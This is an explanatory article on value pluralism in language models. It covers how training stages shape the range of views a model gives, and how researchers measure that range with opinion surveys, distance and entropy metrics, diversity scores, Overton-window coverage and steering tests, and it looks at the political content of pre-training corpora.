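# How pre-training and post-training choices shape value pluralism in language models

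## What does it mean for a language model to represent conflicting values?

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in reply to text. People ask them about abortion, taxation or the care of an ageing parent, on which the public disagrees partly because people weigh values differently. Researchers call a model's capacity to represent that disagreement pluralism. How pluralistic a model is depends on choices its developers make in training: which text it learns from, which example answers they show it, whose judgements they use to score its output, and how strongly they optimise it for high scores.

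A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the tokens of the response. Software produces an answer by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities, so asking the same question twice can give different answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers turn language models into chatbots, Lambert (2025) therefore treats a model as a probability distribution over possible responses.

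A claim about "the model's values" may concern its most likely answer, the spread of its answers, or what it can produce on request. Suppose a model puts 60 per cent of its probability on answers that support a policy and 40 per cent on answers that oppose it. If an operator sets the software to take the most likely token at every step, users may never see an answer that opposes the policy. If the operator instead samples a hundred responses in the ordinary way, about forty will oppose it. Neither result shows whether the model can write a good case against the policy when a user asks for one. A study that only covers default behaviour, meaning responses to prompts that name no perspective, leaves that ability untested.

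### Value pluralism and mere variety

The term "value pluralism" comes from moral philosophy, where it refers to the view, most closely associated with Isaiah Berlin, that there are many genuine values, that they can conflict, and that no common measure or fixed ranking settles every conflict between them. Berlin wrote in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* that "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs", and he thought that values could clash even within one person without any of them being false. His view differs from relativism because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him, he held that some values are valid for all human beings, including people who do not recognise them.

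Researchers on language models use the word more loosely than Berlin did. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set the field's vocabulary, calls a system pluralistic if it is "capable of representing a diverse set of human values and perspectives". This is a weaker idea than Berlin's because representing a 60 to 40 split in a survey shows how many people hold each view, but not whether both views are defensible. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) separates outcome pluralism, the range of answers and options a system offers, from procedural pluralism, the political question of who has authority over how the developers frame the problem, combine people's views and hear appeals. A training experiment can measure outcome pluralism. Procedural pluralism depends on institutions and can't be judged from outputs, since a company could build a model with an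 admirable range of outputs without consulting anybody.

A model can vary its wording without varying its stance. For example, it might have a thousand ways of saying yes to a policy, each with a probability of 0.1%. Its responses would rarely repeat, but they would all take the same side. Detecting this requires adding up the probabilities of all the responses that share a stance (usually support, neutral or oppose) and comparing the totals. Even variety of stance does not establish pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in their survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, that a model can produce many views that nobody in the relevant population holds, and that a narrow spread of answers is right where people agree.

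### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways for a model to be pluralistic.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, political science's term for the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues define an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The window for a question is the set of all its reasonable answers, and a model is Overton-pluralistic if its output covers the whole window and nothing outside it. The definition allows a set of responses to do this together, but it is usually read as asking for a single response that lays out the range. Somebody has to decide where the window ends. If it is too wide, the model gives fringe claims a false balance with well-supported ones, a risk that Sorensen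 and colleagues suggest reducing by stating how much support each answer has. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that a narrow window may silence marginal groups whose views fall outside the mainstream.

A model is steerably pluralistic if it faithfully takes up a given perspective when asked. The definition starts from a list of attributes, which may be values, schools of thought or groups of people, and requires the model to give a response that follows from each one. In *Pluralistic Alignment*, a lecture at Stanford, Sorensen (2025) used the trolley problem, the question of whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills fewer people. A steerable model could answer as a utilitarian, who wants to save the most lives, or as a deontologist, who holds that one must never do harm. The response must reflect the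 perspective faithfully as well as change with the prompt. A model told to answer as an elderly rural voter may depart from its default and still give a stereotyped answer. Scholars disagree about whether personalisation, the fitting of a model to one user's preferences, counts as steerable pluralism. Ziems and colleagues include it, while Wu and Bodhwani keep it separate, arguing that predicting what one person wants does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population.

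Distributional pluralism is about frequencies. Over many samples, the model should give each answer as often as a stated population gives it:

P_model(y | x) ≈ P_population(y | x)

A claim that a model matches the spread of opinion in a population must specify which population. A model that matches adults in the United States may be a poor match for adults in Japan, and it is unclear which population a general-purpose chatbot should match. Proportional matching would also reproduce harmful opinions, so one held by a tenth of the population would appear in a tenth of the answers. Sorensen and colleagues think this kind of pluralism suits a simulated opinion poll far better than customer support, where a business wants the same answer every time.

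Of the three, Overton pluralism seems closest to Berlin, because it asks which answers are defensible. A distributional model only has to count heads.

### One question, four models

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the definitions with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 60 per cent of residents say yes, 40 per cent say no, and both answers are reasonable. The table describes four invented models. Each of the first three has exactly one kind of pluralism.

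| Model | 100 responses to the plain question | Response to a request for an opponent's view |
|---|---|---|
| Overton only | All 100 explain the case for and the case against | The same two-sided explanation |
| Steerable only | All 100 say yes | A case against that opponents would accept as theirs |
| Distributional only | About 60 say yes and about 40 say no | Still yes about 60 times in 100 |
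| None | All 100 say yes | Yes again, or a caricature of the opponents |

The model with no pluralism always gives the majority's answer, so it would get full marks on a test that asked only for the most common opinion, and six in ten residents would agree with it. The steerable model gives the same answer to the plain question, and the two differ only when someone asks for the other side.

More variety would not always improve the match. A fifth model that answered yes fifty times and no fifty times would have the most varied answers two options allow, but it would match the residents less well than the less varied distributional model.

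Some of these properties conflict. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) sorts responses to yes-or-no questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Under that scheme, all hundred of the Overton model's responses count as "both", so they hardly resemble the answers of a population in which everyone picked a side. The model could add that about 60 per cent of residents are in favour, but its own answers would still not follow that distribution. A model that always presents both sides therefore cannot also match, on the same prompt, a public whose members each pick one. The conflict eases across different prompts, since a model might lay out both cases when a user asks for advice and answer yes or no in the right proportions when a survey requires a one-word reply. Steerability concerns prompts that name a perspective, so it is in principle compatible with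 either property.

A model can match a population's overall opinion while misrepresenting the groups within it. Suppose half the residents own no car and 80 per cent of them support the policy, while the other half drive and 40 per cent of them support it. Overall support is 60 per cent. A model that swapped the two groups' views would still say yes 60 per cent of the time when no group is specified, but it would be wrong about both groups when asked about them. Wu and Bodhwani construct a similar case to argue that researchers must say whose preferences count before they claim success.

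### How developers train a model

Training changes the probabilities in stages. In pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert notes that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if completing a quiz. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant. Many papers call the assistant an "aligned" model, which in this literature usually means only that it has been through post-training, whatever its values.

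Post-training commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example prompts paired with the responses it should give. The model still trains by predicting the next token, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. After SFT, it answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France.

The next stage is preference optimisation, which uses training data on which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model, the reward model, to people's choices between responses. They then train the language model on the reward model's scores, often with an algorithm called PPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model. Both methods normally restrain how far the model drifts from its starting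 point. RLHF does this with an explicit KL penalty, whose weight is written β, and a smaller β means a weaker restraint.

Many recipes end with more reinforcement learning, often on tasks such as mathematics and coding where a program can check the answer. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and updates the model according to how each response's score compares with the others. The scores can come from a checking program or from a reward model fitted to human preferences, so readers cannot tell from the name GRPO alone whose judgement the training used.

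A fully documented example is Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then a short stage that teaches the model to handle long documents. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable answers follow. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training about 9. The midtraining data deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning, which matters for any comparison of models before and after post-training. Even a base model may have seen a good deal of assistant-like text, and its answers are not a clean sample of what people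 write on the internet.

Post-training recipes also vary widely. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose three-step procedure became the standard, used on the order of ten thousand examples for SFT. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, followed by about a million preference pairs. DeepSeek R1 put a large round of reinforcement learning before its main round of SFT. By 2026, several developers were training separate specialist models and then teaching a single final model from all of them. Because "post-training" covers such different procedures, a finding about one recipe may not apply to another.

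Lambert observes that the companies with the most capable models have not published their full procedures. Researchers who want to change one training stage and hold the rest fixed need access to the weights, and preferably to the data and intermediate versions. They mostly work with open models of 14 billion parameters or fewer.

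## How can a model's pluralism be measured?

Anyone who has an open model's weights can calculate the probability it gives to an answer, but a probability of 0.6 on "yes" means little without something to compare it with. Opinion polls were an obvious choice because they have carefully worded questions, a fixed list of answers, and a count of how many people chose each one.

### Value surveys

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset built from 15 Pew Research Center polls. It pairs 1,498 multiple-choice questions, on subjects from guns to personal relationships, with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats and people aged 65 or over. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA,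 a similar dataset that compares answers across countries. It combines 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey, which tracks people's beliefs around the world. One World Values Survey question asks whether employers should give citizens priority over immigrants when jobs are scarce, with answers from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly".

Researchers usually give the model a question with lettered options and look at its probabilities for the next token. They keep only the probabilities of the option letters and rescale them to sum to one. If a model gives 0.30 to "A", 0.10 to "B" and 0.60 to all other tokens, its answer distribution becomes 75% "A" and 25% "B", even though it would have written neither letter most of the time.

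A researcher can also get a distribution by sampling many answers and counting them, or by asking the model to state what percentage of people would choose each option. These methods can give very different results. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) describes models that can state a population's distribution fairly well but do not follow it when they answer. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), the mismatch with human answers to World Values Survey questions was 0.037 to 0.046 when models stated a whole distribution, and 0.23 to 0.38 when they gave single answers (measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, defined below, where 0 is a perfect match). A model may therefore contain good information about how the public is divided and still give nearly everyone the same reply. Stated percentages measure that information rather than distributional pluralism,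 which Sorensen and colleagues define in terms of the replies.

The choice of method also affects comparisons between base and post-trained models. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers, measures base models by their token probabilities and post-trained models by the percentages they output, because each type does best that way. This is sensible for testing how well a model can simulate a population, but a gap between the two types then reflects both the training and the difference in method.

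The letters that label the options in a multiple-choice question can also influence a model's answers. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US government household survey, to 43 models. All the models favoured whichever option was labelled "A", and the bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Depending on the order of the options in the question about sex, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could appear to represent a population with far too many women or far too few.

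The standard remedy is to ask the question with the options in every possible order and average the results. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this, base models of every size gave almost perfectly even answers on every question. An even average doesn't show that a model is open-minded. A model that always picks "A", whatever "A" stands for, shows no variety under any single order, but its average over all orders is exactly even.

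### Distances between answer distributions

Once there are two distributions, P for people and Q for the model, a researcher needs a number for how far apart they are. The simplest is total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The sum runs over the possible answers y. If people split 60 to 40 and the model splits 75 to 25, the distance is 0.15.

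Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with M, the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / M(y)]

Jensen-Shannon divergence penalizes a model more heavily than total variation does for giving almost no probability to an answer many people choose. Some papers report the divergence and others its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, so readers have to check which one a paper uses. Durmus and colleagues measure similarity as one minus the distance.

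Neither formula accounts for the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a survey answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale that ends in "not at all". One model always answers "a fair amount", the next option down, and another always answers "not at all". Total variation is 1 for both, although the first model is closer. Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the probability that has to move by the number of steps it moves. The first model is one step away and the second is three. Dividing each distance by the longest possible distance, three, and subtracting the result from one gives alignment scores of 0.67 and 0. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) uses an equivalent formula for ordered options, which sums the gaps between the cumulative shares.

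The distance between a model's distribution of answers and a group's can be small even when the model omits an opinion some of the group hold. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70, 20 and 10 per cent over three answers, and a model that predicts 70, 30 and 0. The total variation distance is only 0.10, yet the model never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose. They recommend reporting missing answers separately.

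The human figures are estimates too. If a survey reached 100 members of a group and 30 of them supported a policy, the usual margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so a model that put support at 35 per cent might be exactly right. This matters most for small groups, which are often the focus of research on pluralism. Differences in translation and interview methods make comparisons between countries more uncertain still.

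### The entropy problem

An awkward property of distances affects much of the evidence on training. Suppose 30 per cent of people support a policy and 70 per cent oppose it. The table compares three invented models with this population. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. With two options, it is 0 bits if one option has all the probability and 1 bit if each has half.

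| | Support / oppose | Total variation from people | Jensen-Shannon distance from people | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 / 70 | – | – | 0.88 |
| Flat model | 50 / 50 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Confident model | 10 / 90 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Very confident model | 2 / 98 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

The flat model would answer 50/50 to any question, so its answer carries no information about this one. The very confident model correctly identifies the majority, but the flat model scores better on both distances. On a question where people split 5 to 95, the order reverses, with the flat model off by 0.45 in total variation and the very confident one by 0.03. A model's average score therefore depends heavily on how many divided questions the survey contains. A change in training that only added noise could raise the score on divided questions, and a flat guess could be mistaken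 for pluralism.

In practice, models seem to have matched some groups because both gave evenly spread answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, after averaging over option orders, models' answers were closer to a uniform distribution, in which every option is equally likely, than to the answers of the United States or any single state. Even GPT-4, the closest to the human data, was nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions. Models also appeared to best represent whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers, and the same pattern held in the Pew and World Values Survey data. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models best matched people who were politically moderate, had lower incomes, or were Protestant or Catholic. In those polls, these groups' answers were the closest to uniform. Santurkar and colleagues found their results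 robust to other prompt formats and option orders, but that check does not rule out this explanation, since a model with uniform answers will give them in any order.

Hu and colleagues deal with part of the problem by building the flat guess into the score:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

Here U is the flat distribution. A perfect match scores 100 and a flat guess scores 0. In practice, the denominator is the average distance across a whole dataset, because it would be zero for a single question where people split evenly. Ten of the 45 models tested scored below zero, so their predictions were worse than a flat guess. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

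By this formula, the very confident model in the table scores −40. The flat model and the confident 10/90 model both score 0, although the flat model favors no answer and the 10/90 model favors the majority's answer too strongly. Reporting entropy alongside the distance distinguishes them.

Variance, a more familiar measure of spread, is a poor substitute for entropy. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) asked models to fill in a psychological questionnaire with five-point answers. When the prompt described no particular person, 60 per cent of the answers fell on the midpoint and the rest on the two ends. Extreme answers inflate variance, so the variance was similar to that in the other test conditions, but entropy was 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for real respondents.

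### Stance in free text

Few people ask chatbots multiple-choice survey questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite evidence that the answer a post-trained model writes out often differs from the letter with the highest first-token probability, so a survey score may be a poor guide to what users read. Researchers can instead let the model write freely and classify its responses.

Many studies take their questions from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots and their ratings of the replies. It includes 8,100 prompts on value-related subjects from participants in 75 countries. Many of these are factual, such as a request to explain the causes of global warming. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) filtered the prompts, rewrote statements as questions, and kept 50 questions on each of 11 topics. The model under test writes five responses to each of these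 550 questions. GPT-4o then estimates the probability that each response supports, opposes or is neutral on the topic. Averaging these probabilities over a topic's questions and responses gives the model's stance distribution for that topic.

The classifier has to label each answer by its stance on the topic, however the question is worded. For example, answering "yes" to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" expresses opposition to immigration. Bhatia and colleagues checked 100 classifications by hand and found that they agreed with human judgement.

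Their measure suits its purpose of tracking how stances move during training, but its topic scores don't show whether a model varies its answer to a given question. A score of half support and half oppose could come from a model that takes both sides of every question, or from one that always supports on 25 questions and always opposes on the other 25. Five samples per question are also too few to detect rare stances reliably. A position that a model takes one time in ten will be missing from all five samples about 59 per cent of the time.

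The "neutral" category is also a problem because it can include refusals, vague answers and careful accounts of both sides. An increase in neutral responses after training therefore does not show whether users get more perspectives or fewer. Lake and colleagues avoid this problem by using separate "both" and "other" labels.

### Variety across samples

Researchers can measure output diversity by sampling several responses to one prompt and calculating how much they differ. This requires neither a list of stances nor human answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) applied four measures to 16 responses per prompt from versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, on tasks that included PRISM.

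One counts distinct sequences of words and so captures variety of wording. Another uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. The score is the average distance between all pairs of responses. The Vendi score starts from the same similarities and estimates how many effectively different responses there are:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

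The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities, divided by the number of responses. Sixteen identical responses score 1, and 16 completely unrelated ones score 16. Eight copies of one text and eight of an unrelated text score 2, while a 15-to-1 split scores about 1.3. The last measure uses a classifier trained on natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh agreement.

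These measures can move in opposite directions. On story-writing prompts, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the fully trained reasoning version, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The post-trained model used more varied language to tell more similar stories, so a researcher who measured only wording would have concluded that post-training increased diversity.

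Such measures are usually tested against human judgement on McDiv, a collection of response sets in which workers wrote five different continuations of a text and then paraphrased one of them five times. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) report in *I've Seen How This Goes* that an embedding measure distinguishes the varied sets from the paraphrased ones with 89.7 per cent accuracy. This is encouraging, but recognising paraphrases is easier than recognising values. An essay for the death penalty and one against it share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so their embeddings may be closer than those of two essays that reach the same verdict for different reasons.

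Random text can also score as diverse, because random samples differ from one another. Khoriaty and colleagues propose multiplying diversity by coherence, meaning the plausibility a base model assigns to each response on its own. In their tests, pure noise scored close to zero. But with one of the two scoring models, sets of scrambled responses still scored higher (0.29) than sets of coherent ones (0.19).

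Contradictions between responses are the hardest case to interpret when measuring pluralism of values. On PRISM prompts, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 still produced responses that contradicted one another, even though their embeddings had become similar. Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this reflects several genuine stances or incoherence. If one response favours a higher minimum wage because it reduces poverty, and another favours it while denying that it has any effect on poverty, an NLI classifier would probably detect a contradiction even though both support the increase. In mathematics or coding, Karouzos and colleagues could measure variety among only the correct answers. Contested questions have no agreed correct answers, so the only comparable check is whether each response makes sense by itself and expresses a view that people hold.

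Low diversity across samples is also ambiguous. Lake and colleagues point out that a longer response may combine several views that a base model would have spread over many samples. Measuring this requires examining the views within a single response.

### Coverage of the Overton window

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents the most direct test of whether one response covers the range of reasonable views. The researchers recruited 1,208 people to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. The benchmark has 60 questions, 45 from PRISM and 15 from an earlier study of political slant, and each participant answered three. For each question, they wrote a short statement of their own view and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' responses represented it. They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

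The votes define the viewpoints. An algorithm groups people who agree and disagree with the same statements, and each group counts as one viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4. The score for a question is then simple:

Coverage = number of viewpoints covered / number of viewpoints found

A question about gun control produced six viewpoints. Suppose a response represents only supporters of stricter laws (61 per cent of participants) and people with a particular mixed position (5 per cent). Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, which gives the same response 0.66. The unweighted score is closer to the definition of Overton pluralism, which includes reasonable views regardless of their popularity.

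The eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. Choosing the best of all eight responses for each viewpoint would still give only 0.69, so some viewpoints were missing from all eight responses. On the weighted measure, a response that satisfied only the largest group on each question would score 0.52, yet seven of the eight models scored lower. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large groups may be noisier, since people who share a view don't always agree on whether a response represents it. If so, some of the shortfall comes from the method.

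Results also depended on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the political questions but had the worst weighted score on the PRISM questions. Although people from many countries wrote the PRISM prompts, only US residents decided which viewpoints counted.

A response can also score high on coverage by listing every view, because the coverage formula has no penalty for adding fringe positions. Wu and Bodhwani argue that researchers should report coverage together with validity, the share of the views in a response that people support.

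Asking over a thousand people to rate each new model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings on the political questions. Its rankings of the models correlated with the human ones at 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging the same person's other ratings. It also overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, giving it 0.33 where people gave it 0.23. The higher score would move Claude from seventh place to second if the other models kept their human scores. A judge this accurate can help developers screen models, but its errors could easily account for a small measured difference between two training methods.

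*PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models overestimated how many distinct viewpoints a text contained and misread concessions, in which a writer grants a point to the other side before rejecting it. Both errors would lead a model used as a judge to rate a one-sided essay as more balanced than it is.

Other tests take viewpoints from text that people wrote for their own purposes. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) splits real discussions into claims and checks how many of them a model's response includes. Coverage fell when users revealed their own belief, so a test that uses only questions without a stated belief may overstate the coverage that opinionated users receive. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares book reviews by models and people. When prompted with descriptions of different reviewers, Gemini 2.5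 covered 98 per cent of the topics that human reviewers raised. Coverage of perspectives, meaning combinations of points that reviewers tend to make together, was considerably lower for all models.

### Tests of steering

All the measures so far can describe default behaviour. Researchers test steerable pluralism by naming a perspective in the prompt and seeing what changes. *POW* (2025) gives models political roles and maps the positions they will argue for. It calls the result a political Overton window, although in Sorensen and colleagues' terms it concerns steerable pluralism. The area of the map shows how far a model will go from its default, but not whether people who hold those positions would recognise the arguments as theirs.

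Surveys allow a stricter test because they record how the named group answered. Santurkar and colleagues described the group to the model in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biography, and as an instruction to pretend to be, say, a Democrat. Durmus and colleagues asked the model how someone from a given country would respond, and in a separate test translated the questions into other languages. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) uses a coarser test on OpinionQA that ignores disagreement within the group. The model passes if its most likely answer is the group's most common one.

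Wu and Bodhwani express success as a gain:

Gain = D(default answers, group's answers) − D(steered answers, group's answers)

D can be any of the distances above. A positive gain means the prompt moved the model's answers closer to the group's. A change in the answers is not enough to show this, because the model may move in the wrong direction or go too far.

Prompting a model to answer as someone from a particular country can overshoot that country's actual opinion. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. It chose "morally unacceptable" 0.8 per cent of the time by default, and 73.9 per cent of the time when asked how someone from Russia would answer. About 31 per cent of Russians gave that answer, so on this option the prompt moved the model from 30 percentage points below Russian opinion to 43 points above it. Across the whole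 set of questions, the same kind of prompt brought the model closer to the countries named, so an average would have hidden this error.

For this reason, Wu and Bodhwani want steering tests to include questions on which groups barely differ. This question was one of them, since about 31 per cent of Americans also chose "morally unacceptable". A faithful model would have given that answer about equally often for both countries.

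## What range of values does pre-training give a model?

Pre-training favours variety, because a model predicts text best when it gives each continuation the probability with which that continuation occurs in the corpus. At every position, the training software looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next, and takes minus its logarithm as the penalty. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss. If P is the distribution of continuations in the corpus after some text x, and Q is the model's distribution, the expected loss is

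L(Q) = −Σ P(y | x) log Q(y | x) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the corpus, which training cannot change. KL(P‖Q) is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the corpus's proportions. Suppose that after a certain passage, 60 per cent of writers support a policy and 40 per cent oppose it. A model that predicts 60/40 has an average loss of 0.97 bits. The loss is slightly higher for a 50/50 prediction, at 1.00, and rises to 1.42 for 90/10. At 99/1 it is 2.67, because the model gives only a 1 per cent chance to opposition, which occurs 40 per cent of the time.

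Text that begins "As a lifelong trade unionist, I believe" continues differently from text that begins "As a small-business owner, I believe", and a model lowers its pre-training loss by learning both patterns. A base model can therefore contain many distributions of opinion, and steerable pluralism relies on using the prompt to select among them. When the prompt names no perspective, the best prediction reflects the opinions of whoever tends to write text that starts that way.

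Real training only approaches this minimum, and it does so on web pages and books, which rarely show people filling in questionnaires. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models of every size spread their survey answers almost evenly across the options, so a model can fit its corpus well and still give uninformative answers to a poll.

### Whose views a corpus contains

Even a model that matched its pre-training data perfectly would reflect how often views appear in documents rather than how many people hold them. Suppose 60 people in a town support a policy and 40 oppose it, and each supporter posts one comment while each opponent posts three. The comments then split 60 to 120, and a model that has learned them perfectly will oppose the policy two times in three.

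The people who write web pages are an unusual group. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied 10.3 million English-language websites with a page describing their creator. Three-quarters belonged to organisations. Most came from the United States or the United Kingdom, and the individual creators worked most often in the arts, design and media.

Governments also affect what people publish. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, argues that Russian-language text on subjects such as gay rights reflects a single official view because the law suppresses the alternatives. The developers therefore filter Russian text more heavily. This may remove propaganda, but it can't add the opinions that people were afraid to publish.

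Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much text coordinated by the Chinese state reaches a training corpus in *State media control influences large language models*. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset of web text, for documents that share long passages with newspaper articles scripted by the government or with articles from a Communist Party study app. About 1.6 per cent matched, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would leave most of the matching documents in the corpus.

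State media can make up a larger share of web data in languages with little web text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that the share is as much as 17.8 per cent in Uyghur. Its definition of state media includes editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so a high share does not necessarily mean propaganda.

### The political content of three models' corpora

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) made the most detailed count of political text in training data in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They chose Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters), Falcon 2 (11 billion) and Pythia (12 billion), whose corpora are public and do not overlap. After leaving out code and mathematics, they drew uniform random samples of 500,000 documents from the main Olmo corpus and 200,000 from each of the others, then discarded non-English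 text. Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. A document counted as political if either model labelled it left- or right-leaning, and the researchers used Gemma's label when the two models picked opposite sides.

| Corpus | Use | Documents classified | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
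| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pre-training | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, mid-training | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

On average, 5.4 per cent of the documents in these corpora took a political side, compared with 2.5 per cent in Olmo 3's post-training data. The main Olmo corpus is also more than a thousand times larger than the post-training datasets, so nearly all the political text a model is trained on comes from pre-training.

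The ratios depend on the classifier's accuracy. In a test on human-labelled news articles, it correctly identified 75 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. It also labelled 14 per cent of the neutral articles as left- or right-leaning. Because well over 90 per cent of a corpus is neutral, even a much lower rate of this error would inflate the share counted as political.

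Ceron and colleagues also measured political lean by news outlet, which does not rely on the classifier's choice between left and right. Of the political documents from 94 major US news outlets, 80 to 86 per cent came from left-leaning outlets. But 74 of the 94 outlets lean left, so a corpus that took the same number of political documents from each outlet would get 79 per cent of them from left-leaning outlets.

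Even when most documents lean left, many take the other side. Ceron and colleagues also labelled each document's stance on eight policy issues. In RefinedWeb, 234 documents supported restrictive migration policy and 280 opposed it. The most lopsided issue was environmental protection, which 839 documents supported and 217, about a fifth, opposed. A model that matched this corpus would regularly argue against the majority position on all eight issues.

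They scored each corpus on each issue as (support − oppose) / (support + oppose), which runs from −1 to 1. They then prompted the models with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, collected 2,160 answers to each, and scored the models on the same scale. The correlation between corpus and model scores averaged 0.88 over seven model-dataset pairings, three of which involve post-trained models. Among the base models, the correlation was 0.92 and 0.91 for Olmo 3 with its two corpora, 0.88 for Falcon 2, and 0.66 for Pythia. Pythia gave many unusable answers, and its correlation was not statistically significant.

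Each correlation is calculated from eight issues. The left-leaning answer is support on four of them and opposition on the other four. A hypothetical model that took the left-leaning side equally strongly on all eight would correlate with RefinedWeb at 0.91, slightly higher than Falcon 2 does. A high correlation therefore shows little more than that the corpus and the model lean the same way. It also does not show that a model's answers reflect its own corpus in particular, because the four corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. Falcon 2's answers would correlate almost as strongly with the Pile, which its developers did not use, as with RefinedWeb.

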